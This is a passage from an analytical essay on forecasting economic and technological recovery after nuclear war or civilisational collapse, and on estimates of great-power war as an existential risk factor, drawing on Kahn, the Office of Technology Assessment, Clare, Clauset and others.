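The pattern resembles the split in world science after 1914, when the fields that depended most on foreign work lost the most. The day after the drone strike on its head office, Ukraine's academy urged scientists elsewhere to cut ties with Russia, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyiv academy urges scientists to cut Russia ties after drone strike* (2026). But Russia is less isolated than Germany was in 1919, because it has expanded its scientific links with neighbouring countries and China has not joined the sanctions. In a war between an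 American and a Chinese bloc, scientists on each side would lose access to a much larger share of the world's research than Russian scientists have lost since 2022.

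## Forecasts of recovery after nuclear war and collapse

Foreign money and parts have kept Ukraine's arms industry growing, but a large nuclear war might leave no country able to supply either. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how fast the survivors could rebuild with what they had left. The best-known attempt is by Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

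| Dead | Years of economic recuperation | Growth needed if output falls by the same share as population (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 million | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 5 | 1.1 |
| 20 million | 10 | 1.2 |
| 40 million | 20 | 1.3 |
| 80 million | 50 | 1.2 |
| 160 million | 100 | 2.2 |

The first two columns are Kahn's. The third is calculated from the American population of 1960, about 180 million. Every row except the last needs growth of less than 1.5 percent a year, which makes the forecast look modest. But attacks on cities would destroy a larger share of machinery and specialised work than of the population, so the growth actually needed would be higher. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post sympathetic to Kahn, argues that his point was the hundredfold range in recovery times, which gave both sides a reason to spare cities.

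### How Kahn reasoned

Kahn had explained his thinking to Congress in June 1959, in hearings published in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He divided the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and much of the nation's wealth. Even if an attack destroyed the A country completely, he said, the B country could probably rebuild it in about ten years. In his written statement, he predicted that output would return to half its prewar level in the first year and recover fully in five to fifteen years.

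Doubling output in five years takes growth of 14.9 percent a year, compared with 7.2 percent for ten years and 4.7 percent for fifteen. Kahn's main precedent was the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years (Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). That is about 7 percent a year, a little less than West Germany managed in the 1950s. Countries have therefore achieved the rate that the ten-year forecast requires, but only through catch-up growth and under favourable conditions. The Soviet government, for example, had survived the war, had moved many factories east out of the Germans' reach, and took industrial equipment from its occupation zone afterwards.

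Rebuilding also cannot replace people. Suppose an attack kills a third of the workforce and destroys half the capital. With the production function used for war sites, output falls to 61 percent of its earlier level. Once the survivors have rebuilt all the capital, output reaches only 75 percent of its earlier level, although output per person is 13 percent higher than before the attack. Regaining the old total requires population growth or better technology. If technology improved by 2 percent a year, this would take another 14 years. A forecast needs to state whether "recovery" means total output or output per person, since Kahn used both.

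His figures also depend on the country preparing in advance, and he proposed spending $500 million on radiation meters, improvised shelters, evacuation plans and research. They also depend on survivors going back to work. He thought they would bury their dead, mourn and carry on.

They also had to accept contaminated food. Fallout contains strontium-90, which collects in bone. Kahn suggested sorting food into grades, with the cleanest for children and pregnant women and the most contaminated for people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before bone cancer developed. He guessed that a cleaner grade would cost 5 or 10 cents more a quart, but an official at the Atomic Energy Commission told him the difference would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that if people refused contaminated food, the country would not recover quickly, because effort would go into growing clean food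 instead of rebuilding.

The weakest assumption is that the loss of the cities, the deaths and the fallout would not make one another worse. Kahn's colleagues had considered these problems one at a time. He told the committee that they had never studied what would happen if everything occurred at once, though he believed "moderately strongly" that the interactions would not be crucial in an attack of the size under discussion. He was sure they would matter in a larger one.

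Kahn was more cautious than his table suggests. About 20 people had worked on the underlying study, RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), for an average of four months each. He said of the ten-year estimate, "we have no faith in that calculation", and added that nobody knew whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic. He defended using numbers because he thought they communicate a guess more accurately than words do. He warned that arsenals were growing and that a war in 1975 or 2000 might be far worse, so the table was not meant to apply to today's weapons.

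### Hirshleifer and the historical record

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the optimists better evidence in a survey of historical disasters, which he completed at RAND for the US Air Force in April 1963. Essential Scholars (2023) quotes his conclusion that the popular picture of survivors regressing to savagery "can draw no support from the historical record". In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but saw no historical reason for pessimism about the eventual outcome.

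His later encyclopedia article, *Disaster and Recovery*, discusses Germany and Japan after 1945 and the nineteenth-century economist John Stuart Mill's explanation of why devastated countries recover so fast. Mill argued that people constantly use up and replace most of their wealth anyway, so an invading army destroys food, clothing and tools that the inhabitants would have had to reproduce within a few years. But this held only if the population survived, did not starve afterwards, and kept its skills, its land and most of its durable buildings. A nuclear attack on cities could violate all of these conditions.

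Hirshleifer did find cases in which an economy failed even though its resources were intact. In a passage that DBx (2021) quotes in *Quotation of the Day*, he attributed these failures to threats to property and the breakdown of money. In Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, for example, the government seized grain and suppressed private trade, farmers planted less, and production collapsed. Production recovered after the government allowed markets again. Hirshleifer had raised the same danger in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1956), arguing that the social and political effects of bombing might outweigh the material ones because survivors could leave valuable resources idle or misuse them.

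He also studied the Black Death of 1348–50, in *Disaster and Recovery* (1966). The plague killed perhaps a third to a half of western Europeans without damaging buildings, tools or fields. Labour became scarce and real wages eventually rose, as the production function would predict. But England's population did not return to its 1348 level until the seventeenth century. If invention depends on the number of potential inventors, as Turchin and colleagues' results suggest, a society could be richer per person for generations and still advance more slowly.

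None of these disasters resembles a general nuclear war. Fourteenth-century villages produced most of what they needed, so they could lose many of their people without losing a supply chain. Germany and Japan had help from the United States. The record is good evidence that survivors usually cooperate and rebuild, but it is little guide to what happens when an industrial economy loses its cities and its trading partners at the same time.

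### Bottlenecks and the race against dwindling stocks

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was much less hopeful. It considered several sizes of attack. An attack aimed only at American missile silos and bombers would cause enormous losses but at worst slightly impair the country's capacity to grow. A large attack on economic targets, however, could create bottlenecks, in which the loss of one product stops the production of many others. For example, a country with half its steelworks but no working oil refineries cannot produce half its former output.

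The office did not think that a lack of people or materials would necessarily prevent recovery. It judged that even a few million people can sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, and that survivors would at first probably have enough of every essential except medicines. But more rural people than city people would survive, so key technical skills would be missing. This weakens Kahn's argument, since the B country would have to rebuild the A country without many of the people who knew how the A country worked.

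Organisation would be the worst problem. People would not leave home to work if they expected looters. They would also need payment in something they trusted, and barter and ration cards are poor substitutes for money. A government planning the recovery would want to know which stocks and machines had survived, but owners would hide them for fear of confiscation. Uncertain ownership would discourage even temporary repairs. The country might split into regions, which could then fight one another.

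The office described the outcome as a race in which survivors, living partly off existing stocks, have to restore production before the stocks run out. Suppose they need 100 units of goods a year, have 150 in storage and can produce 40 in the first year. If they raise production by 15 units a year, the shortfalls are 60, 45, 30 and 15, so the stocks last four years and production meets their needs in the fifth. If they raise it by only 10 units a year, the stocks run out after three years and the survivors are 30 units short in the fourth. Hungry workers and worn-out tools then reduce production further. The office thought this spiral might return the United States to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

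A small difference in the speed of repair can thus lead to two very different futures, which cannot be seen in a single average growth rate. Kahn's figures also leave out the first stage, the years of further decline that the office expected after the attack as machines wore out faster than anyone could replace them. If output fell by half and then by another 10 percent a year for three years, full recovery ten years after the attack would require seven years of 15.5 percent annual growth, which hardly any country has achieved.

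The office did not estimate the probability that industry would collapse in the attacked countries, because nobody knew how to. It considered the effects that analysts could not calculate at least as important as those they could. Government studies had counted deaths and targets destroyed, but the problem of national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis".

A 1973 simulation for the US government predicted full recovery within 15 years for every attack size tested, although the largest attack was five times the smallest. That result is hard to believe of any model that includes bottlenecks. A 1979 study for the government's emergency agency, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Three Volume 1979 FEMA Study Economic Recovery Following Nuclear Attack*, asked the better question of whether survival or collapse follows automatically from the damage or depends on how officials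 manage the economy. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a review from the same period, found no single factor that would rule out recovery and no way to prove that it would happen. In *The Consequences of Nuclear War*, Cochrane and Mileti (1986) still found that most of the research was dated economic theory, with little on how people would behave or how they would rebuild without money, foreign aid or oil.

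### Food, and the possibility of worldwide collapse

Kahn and the Office of Technology Assessment wrote before scientists had worked out that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years. The office said its account of recovery assumed no significant ecological damage. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and that more than 5 billion people could die in the resulting famine. The amount of soot is very uncertain because it depends on which targets the weapons hit, how much burns and how high the smoke rises.

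Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated maize harvests at more than 38,000 places after nuclear wars of different sizes. Global production fell by about 7 percent after a regional nuclear war and by 80 percent after the largest war they considered, and it took between 7 and 12 years to recover. Switching to varieties that mature faster in cool conditions raised production by about 10 percent compared with no adaptation. That would help after a regional war, but after the largest war it would raise the harvest only from about 20 percent of normal to about 22 percent, which would still leave most people without food unless other sources made up the difference.

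Farming would also suffer if factories stopped but the weather stayed normal. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated that without industrial fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields of the main crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, and by 35 to 48 percent once those ran out. Running out of stocks before industry was rebuilt would be most dangerous in farming, because people who had to return to farming by hand would not be available to repair the fertiliser plants.

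A war on this scale could cause a collapse, meaning the loss of industrial production and central government across most of the world. A small group of researchers has studied whether humanity would recover. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains their interest through the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99 percent, because it would also prevent all future generations. If the surviving 1 percent could never rebuild, much of that difference would disappear.

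Luisa Rodriguez, who has done some of the most detailed work on recovery from collapse, considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of humanity. She thought it very unlikely that even the worst, which would leave about 800,000 people, would lead directly to extinction. Survivors would be scattered across many places, and some regions would escape the worst effects. Large stocks of food and goods per person would give survivors time to learn to farm. According to a summary of her interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), 300 survivors would be enough to restore the population. Rodriguez described her research as a first step rather than a decisive one, and in that study she did not estimate the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely.

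Seth Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, treat the survival of people, the return of farming and the return of industry as separate steps. The last matters most for the pace of technology, but there is more historical reason to expect farming to return than industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so it would probably return even if survivors had forgotten it. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and every other country that industrialised learned from an earlier example.

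In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that rebuilding civilization would probably be easier than building it the first time, because survivors would have tools, books, domesticated plants and animals, and ruins full of metal. William MacAskill is similarly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and thinks recovery would be likely even if 99 percent of people died. Timothy Maher and Seth Baum (2013), however, called recovery highly uncertain and pointed out that survivors might live in small communities cut off from trade, each of which would have to rebuild on its own.

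These views depend partly on how complete the collapse is. P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* describes a collection of essays, including one on recovery by Haydn Belfield, in which contributors look for patterns in the fall of earlier civilisations. But when Rome lost its western provinces, the eastern empire and Persia survived, and a nuclear war might also spare some countries. New Zealand has about 5 million people, which would put it within the Office of Technology Assessment's range for a modern economy, and it exports far more food than it eats. However, it imports most of its machinery, and it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. If even one such country kept its industry running, the rest of the world could learn from it, and recovery would look more like Kahn's B country rebuilding the A country than like a second Industrial Revolution.

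### Coal, oil and scrap metal

The most common objection to Ord's view is that the first industrial societies used up the fuel that was easiest to extract. British miners in the eighteenth century dug coal from shallow seams with hand tools. They burned some of it in steam engines that pumped water out of deeper mines, which supplied coal for more engines. Most of those shallow seams are gone. Survivors might need machines to reach the remaining coal, but also need coal to make those machines.

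The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the heat from coal with heat from wood would have taken 13 percent of the land in England and Wales in 1750, 35 percent in 1800 and 150 percent in 1850. Lewis Dartnell, the author of a guide to rebuilding civilisation, concluded in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

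Ord replies that abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. Companies now strip the soil off thick seams near the surface, leaving them exposed. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming has produced more than 50 million tonnes in a year, over three times what Britain mined in 1800. Flooding and landslips would damage abandoned mines, and most survivors would live far from Wyoming. But some coal would still be near the surface, so the strongest version of the depletion argument is wrong at present.

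A shortage of fuel could eventually prevent recovery from a collapse, which MacAskill counts as a reason to stop burning coal now. Each cycle of collapse and recovery would also leave less fuel for the next, so a civilisation that could rebuild once might be unable to do it a third time.

Oil is a harder problem because much of what remains lies under the sea or in rock that drillers have to fracture. But Britain industrialised without it. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas made from wood, and Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal. A smaller population would also have more wood per person. Wrigley's figures are for a crowded country, and after a 99 percent loss of population each survivor would have a hundred times as much land. The shortage would return as the population grew, though survivors would already know how to build water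 turbines and generators.

Metals would be easier to obtain, because cities contain vast amounts of steel, copper and aluminium already extracted from ore. Melting scrap aluminium takes about 5 percent of the energy needed to produce new aluminium. Steel rusts, so this advantage would shrink over the centuries. Specialised alloys and microchips would be of little use to people who could not repair or reproduce them.

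Climate and disease are less predictable. Soot would clear from the atmosphere within about a decade, but warming from carbon dioxide would last for thousands of years and could make farming less reliable in some regions. Small, scattered groups would be hard for a new epidemic to wipe out, but their isolation would also keep them from sharing seeds, skills and medicines.

### How fast survivors would advance

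Forecasts of recovery are hard to compare because forecasters often don't define the term. In the comments on Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would …*, one reader asked whether she meant the time until people surpass present technology, until a stable society begins to advance again, or until average income returns to its present level. Another assumed she meant the time until humanity regained the ability to destroy itself, because she had considered only natural causes of extinction in the meantime.

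How much the pace of recovery matters depends on what is being forecast. Suppose that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in any century, which is roughly Ord's estimate. If recovery took 1,000 years, the chance of extinction during that time would be 0.1 percent. If it took 10,000 years, the chance would still be only 1 percent. A tenfold error in the pace therefore makes little difference to a forecast of long-run survival, unless the smaller population is much more vulnerable than humanity has been in the past. The same error would make a large difference to a forecast of when a dangerous technology will return.

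The simplest assumption is that progress resumes at its old rate. This is reasonable for a country that keeps its government and most of its industry, once it has finished rebuilding, since West Germany returned to roughly its earlier trend. After a collapse, it is unclear which old rate to use, because reaching today's technology took about 325 years from 1700 but more than 10,000 from the beginnings of agriculture. A forecaster who chooses 2 percent a year because modern economies grow at that rate assumes that modern institutions have already returned.

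Others expect faster progress because survivors would already know much of what earlier generations had to discover. Catch-up growth works this way, and late industrialisers such as Japan and South Korea did cover in decades what had taken Britain more than a century. But they could buy machines abroad, hire foreign engineers and sell to rich customers, and survivors of a collapse could not. The First World War is a better guide to how much written knowledge helps, because American chemical firms had Germany's patents and still needed years to learn how to use them.

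Skills can disappear even in rich countries at peace. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a classified material for its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who had made it had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed work on the warheads by at least a year, even though the staff had laboratories, money and some of the original material.

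The advantage of having technical knowledge from before the collapse would fade with time. An engineer aged 30 when the collapse came could teach others for perhaps 40 years. If survivors restarted a few power stations and machine shops within that time, much practical knowledge would pass to people who used it. If they only farmed for two generations, their descendants would have only books, since digital records are useless without working computers. Even then, knowing that something is possible would help. A society that knew about germs, electricity and the periodic table would avoid many of its ancestors' dead ends.

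The third assumption is that progress would be slower because there would be fewer people and less energy. Regrowing the population could alone add centuries. The table starts from a population of 8 billion before the collapse and shows how long survivors would take to return to 1 billion, about the world population in 1800. Growth of 1 percent a year would be very fast for a farming society, while 0.1 percent is closer to the rate before industrialisation.

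| Survivors | Years to reach 1 billion at 1% a year | Years at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (90% die) | 20 | 220 |
| 80 million (99% die) | 250 | 2,500 |
| 800,000 (99.99% die) | 720 | 7,100 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

Recovery may not require a billion people. Britain had only about 10 million in 1800, though it traded with much of the world. Small populations are better at using known technology than at inventing more, because one person can copy a design that took thousands to develop. But small populations also support fewer specialists. Making microchips requires suppliers in dozens of countries, and a few million survivors could not fill all the jobs involved.

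The three assumptions probably apply at different stages. Where most people, skills and institutions survive, fast catch-up growth is plausible for a decade or two, as Kahn expected, if survivors restore production before their stocks run out. Where most are lost, the first decades would bring decline. Early industrial technology might then return faster than it first developed, perhaps in one or two centuries, because the methods are simple and the books would survive somewhere. Progress would slow again as survivors approached technologies that need large populations and long supply chains, and prior knowledge would not help them develop technologies that did not exist before the war. These durations are guesses, and no historical case is close enough to test them.

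### Dangerous technology the second time

A rebuilt civilisation would eventually regain nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. It might handle them more carefully because it would know from the start what they could do. In 1945 hardly anyone outside a secret project had thought about controlling atomic bombs. Survivors of a nuclear war could agree on inspections before anyone had rebuilt a reactor, and develop vaccines and disease monitoring before rebuilding the tools for making new pathogens.

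Earlier disasters suggest that remembering them does more to limit the use of weapons than their production. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons, and the armies fighting in Europe from 1939 mostly kept to this, though they all held stocks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the superpowers went on building them for decades. The memory of the First World War also did not prevent a second one 21 years later.

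There are also reasons to expect a worse outcome. Everyone would already know that nuclear weapons work, which was once a secret that delayed other countries' first bombs. Some warheads and stocks of plutonium would survive, and a small state that recovered first could use them to dominate its neighbours. If several rivals recovered together, they would be in the kind of tournament Hoffman describes, and each would have a reason to rebuild its weapons before its hospitals. Scarcity might also favour rulers who take what they need by force. MacAskill argues that moral views people now take for granted, such as the rejection of slavery, depended partly on historical accident, so a second civilisation might not adopt them.

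The speed of recovery affects both sides of this argument. If industry returned within 50 years, people who had lived through the war could still warn against another, but the hatreds that caused it would also remain, and weapons might return before stable governments did. If recovery took 500 years, governments would have longer to develop, but people would know of the war only from old books, which they might not believe.

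## Great-power war in estimates of existential risk

A great-power war could make human extinction more likely even if it killed only a small share of humanity, because governments might rush dangerous weapons into use or stop cooperating against pandemics. Writers on the long-term future therefore treat such a war mainly as a risk factor, meaning something that raises other existential risks even if it isn't an existential catastrophe itself. The term comes from medicine, where smoking is a risk factor for heart disease.

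The size of a risk factor is the amount of risk that would disappear without it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He guessed that about a tenth of that risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would stay at peace, so such wars account for about 1.7 percentage points. The *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, quotes the stronger claim that most of the risk comes from hot or cold wars between great powers.

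### Clare's model

The researcher Stephen Clare tried to break this risk into parts in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), which he posted online as "poppinfresh". He described three pathways to disaster:

1. Tension between great powers makes other dangers worse, even without a war.
2. A war kills everyone, or damages civilisation so badly that it never recovers.
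3. Humanity survives the war, but a second disaster strikes while it is weak, or the victor imposes bad values permanently.

Clare considered the United States, China, India and Russia. He estimated a 35 percent chance of serious direct fighting between great powers by 2100, a 10 percent chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster.

He calculated the last figure by dividing the pathways into steps and multiplying their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, he gave a worldwide totalitarian takeover after a war a 1 percent chance and such a regime a 1 percent chance of being permanent, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. He thought a fatal second disaster was about as unlikely, partly because he expected a fairly quick recovery from most wars.

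Existing nuclear weapons also added little to the estimated risk. Rodriguez estimated an 11 percent chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare suggested about 5 percent, because scientists dispute the underlying research, and even a severe winter might not threaten civilisation everywhere.

More than 99 percent of the risk in his model comes from weapons that do not exist yet. The table gives his ranges for this pathway, with example values from within them.

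| Step | Range if there is a great-power war | Range if there is none | Example, war | Example, no war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a powerful new weapon | Over 50% | Over 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Someone deploys it | 30–70% | 5–30% | 50% | 15% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% | 0.1–15% | 8% | 4% |
| All three steps | | | 2.8% | 0.42% |

With a 35 percent chance of war, the total risk in the example is:

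0.35 × 2.8 + 0.65 × 0.42 = 1.25 percent

Guaranteed peace would reduce this to 0.42 percent, so war is responsible for about two thirds of the risk.

The result depends most on the last step. Moving the estimate for that step from one end of Clare's wartime range to the other changes the risk after a war from 0.18 to 8.75 percent. There is no data on weapons that haven't been invented yet. Clare expected further research to change some of his estimates by a factor of ten.

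Several academics he consulted strongly disliked the model. They pointed out that it omits feedback, such as new weapons increasing the tension that led to their development, and that smaller states could develop such weapons too. Stefan Schubert, a commenter, added that if future weapons drive the risk, a small, technologically advanced state might matter more than a great power with an old nuclear arsenal.

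### The later estimates

In 2023 Clare published new figures in *Great power conflict*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has since updated it. He began with the historical rate of about two great-power wars per century, which gives roughly a 2 percent chance of war each year and an 80 percent chance of at least one war over 80 years. At that rate, there was only a 20 percent chance of avoiding a major war for the 80 years since 1945, so the fact that none occurred is some evidence that such wars have become less likely. After adjusting for this possibility, he estimated a 45 percent chance of a major great-power war by 2100.

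He also gave a one-in-three chance of some kind of great-power war by 2050. At a constant annual rate, a 45 percent chance by 2100 would imply only about 20 percent by 2050. The one-in-three estimate makes sense only if the next few decades are unusually dangerous or if it includes smaller wars.

Other forecasts vary with the definition of war. In March 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20 percent chance of a third world war with at least 10 million deaths before 2050. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* cites a 2025 Atlantic Council survey in which 40 percent of respondents expected a world war within ten years. The 40 percent is the share of respondents who expected a war, not an estimate of its probability.

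| Clare's estimates | 2022 model | 80,000 Hours profile |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2100 | 35% | 45% |
| Extinction-level war this century | 0.1–1% | 0.025–1% |
| Existential disaster this century | 1–2% | 0.05–2% |

The low end of the range for existential disaster fell twentyfold, even though the estimated chance of war rose. Clare got the new low figure by adding separate estimates for five sources of risk. 80,000 Hours had put the existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01 percent over a century, and he guessed that half of that, 0.005 percent, came through major wars. He then assumed the same figure for each of conventional war, biological weapons, AI and unknown future weapons, which brought the total to 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. He doubled this to 0.05 percent to include wars that leave survivors but permanently worsen humanity's future.

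In *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, Clare said he had earlier overestimated the risk of an extinction-level war, though other routes to disaster partly offset this. The two totals also differ in scope, because the profile counts only disasters that a war causes directly, while the 2022 model has a branch for new weapons deployed without a great-power war.

The low 2023 estimate is less reliable than its precision suggests. Future weapons accounted for nearly all the risk in the 2022 estimate but only a fifth of it in the low 2023 estimate, even though Clare had no new evidence about what those weapons would be.

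### Where the pace of technology enters

Clare argues that leaders who expect a war make larger and riskier investments in weapons. Founders Pledge similarly concludes that competition between great powers has sped up, and sometimes caused, the development of transformative technologies. The atomic bomb is the obvious example.

Clare uses historian Ian Morris's index of war-making capacity to show how much weapons can change in a century. The index combines the number of fighters a state can field with the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their defences and their supplies. Morris estimated that Western capacity rose fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000, an average of 4 percent a year, but called this "no more than a guesstimate". Clare replies that even if the estimate is five times too high, capacity still rose tenfold. Growth this century should be slower if that rise was exceptional,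 but if it was the start of a new trend, someone will have to invent weapons at least ten times as destructive as hydrogen bombs.

The index is weak evidence that war caused the rise. Larger economies can afford more weapons, and the world economy has grown more than tenfold since the Second World War. Comparing 1900 with 2000 also cannot separate the war years from the peaceful ones.

Clare's numbers do not include a separate wartime rate of technological development. He left the tension pathway out of the calculation because he was too uncertain about it. He also used the same estimate of the chance that someone develops a new weapon whether or not there is a war. War therefore raises the risk in his model only because states at war are more likely to deploy the weapon, and to do so on a large scale.

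Adding a wartime rate would change the example only moderately. If war raised the chance of developing the weapon from 70 to 90 percent, total risk would rise from 1.25 to about 1.5 percent. If war instead disrupted research and cut the chance to 50 percent, total risk would fall to about 1 percent. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the last step.

But the date of a weapon's arrival matters too, especially if a defence against it comes later. Suppose that in peacetime a weapon would take 20 years to develop and a defence 30, leaving the world exposed for 10 years. If war doubled the pace of both, they would arrive after 10 and 15 years, and the exposure would last 5 years. If war doubled the pace of the weapon alone, the exposure would last 20 years. A general speed-up could therefore make the world safer, but shifting effort from defences to weapons would make it more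 dangerous.

Clare makes the related point that tension may also speed up defensive technology, which could prevent accidents as well as attacks. In Ukraine, each side has usually found some way to counter the other's new drones. But a defence developed in response could come too late against a weapon that could cause a worldwide disaster the first time anyone used it. Weapons research can also deliberately undo a defence, as with the Soviet work on antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

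Tension could also be beneficial because governments that distrust one another may adopt different policies, and so avoid all making the same mistake. Clare suggested that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had responded as the United States did. But tension also makes it harder for governments to agree on limits for dangerous technology, and Clare was unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

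The longer-term effect is even harder to judge because it depends on the pace of technology after the war. Dangerous weapons might arrive decades later than in peacetime if the fighting ruined the leading laboratories and chip factories, or sooner than in peacetime if the rivals survived and kept preparing for another war.

### Estimating the largest wars from smaller ones

A different way to estimate the risk of extinction is to extrapolate from past wars. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. In simplified form:

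chance that a war kills at least x soldiers = constant × x^−(α − 1)

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested this on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A power law with an exponent (α) of 1.53 fitted the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With that exponent, a war ten times as large is only 3.4 times less likely.

Clauset also found that wars of all sizes appear to have started at a steady rate. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century, or about 35 percent between 2022 and 2100. Clare's estimate of 10 percent for a deadlier war is much lower, partly because he gave weight to the possibility that peace has become more durable. Clauset's data cannot rule this out, but the relatively peaceful pattern since 1945 would have to continue for about another hundred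 years before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller extended a power law to human extinction in his book *Only the Dead* and estimated that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in a century, the chance that at least one does is about 1.5 percent.

This calculation is very sensitive to α. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports that Braumoeller and two other researchers got values between about 1.5 and 1.7. Eight billion deaths would be about 480 times the number of soldiers killed in the Second World War. A war that has already reached the size of the Second World War has a 1 in 22 chance of growing that much if α is 1.5, but a 1 in 75 chance if α is 1.7.

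Counting only soldiers makes the estimate too low. If one civilian dies for every soldier, about 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, which makes such a war about 40 percent more likely when α is 1.5. But Clare thought 1.5 percent per century was too high overall. A conventional war on that scale would be extremely hard to organise, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone died.

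The formula must also fail at some point, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) account for this limit in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. None of the 565 conflicts in their data, which cover two thousand years, killed more than 19 percent of the world's population. Even with the limit, they estimate that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because so few of the largest possible wars have happened.

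*Can a war cause human extinction once again not on priors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the estimated risk depends on the type of curve chosen. It fits more than 100 types to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, measuring deaths as a share of world population. A power law gave an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year, almost the same as an earlier estimate by Clare. The essay's preferred estimate, the median of the 100 best-fitting curves, was about 1 in 16 trillion a year. Curves that fitted the data almost equally well gave risks from zero to 15.7 percent a year.

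A tenth of those years is only about 20 data points, and 12 of them come from the two world wars. The highest result is absurd, since at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. The preferred one is far too confident, because no war in the data involved a large nuclear exchange. Even a 1 percent chance that the method is wrong and the true risk is one in a million a year would add 1 in 100 million to the annual risk, over 100,000 times the preferred estimate. Clauset, whom the author consulted, said such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

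The data also don't show that better weapons have made wars larger. Clauset calls it a mystery that the pattern of war sizes stayed so stable while technology, population and the number of states changed enormously. If Morris's estimates are even roughly right, war-making capacity rose many times over without a detectable change in the pattern. One explanation is that states have held back their most destructive weapons. If so, we can learn little from past wars about one in which states used those weapons.

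### What a better model would need

A more useful model would describe how a war grows. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars usually become large by escalating, not by starting large or lasting unusually long. In each additional year of fighting, deaths had about a 10 percent chance of at least doubling and a 1 percent chance of rising tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but large wars between states did not. The evidence on wars between states comes from only 18 conflicts and cannot show whether fear of nuclear retaliation would stop a great-power war from growing.

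Clauset and colleagues could not explain why some wars start larger than others, or how escalation depends on the states involved. A forecaster would need to know both. They would also need to know which weapons each side had, so that they could treat a war in 2080 differently from one in 2030.

The model would also need dates for new weapons and for the defences against them, with separate rates of progress for the tense years before a war, the war itself and the years afterwards. Suppose a weapon is 40 years away at the peacetime pace. Progress is a quarter faster than that during 10 years of tension, then twice the peacetime pace during a four-year war. If the pace then returns to normal, the weapon arrives after 33.5 years. If war damage instead holds progress to half the peacetime pace for the next 15 years, the weapon arrives after 41 years, a year later than without the war.

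These figures are invented, but the cases suggest how to choose better ones. The model should assign a faster wartime pace to weapons research than to civilian research, and a slower pace to a country whose factories are under attack than to one out of range. It should also let the weapons affect the chance of war, since a state that expects its rival to get a decisive weapon may attack first.

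## A war over Taiwan in forecasts of advanced AI

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, a move that could lead to war with the United States. Taiwan makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their systems. A war there could push governments to spend far more on AI while cutting off AI companies' main source of chips. In World War II, by contrast, the United States lost most of its natural rubber supply in 1942, but its radar and atomic bomb projects did not depend on rubber.

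### Chips from Taiwan

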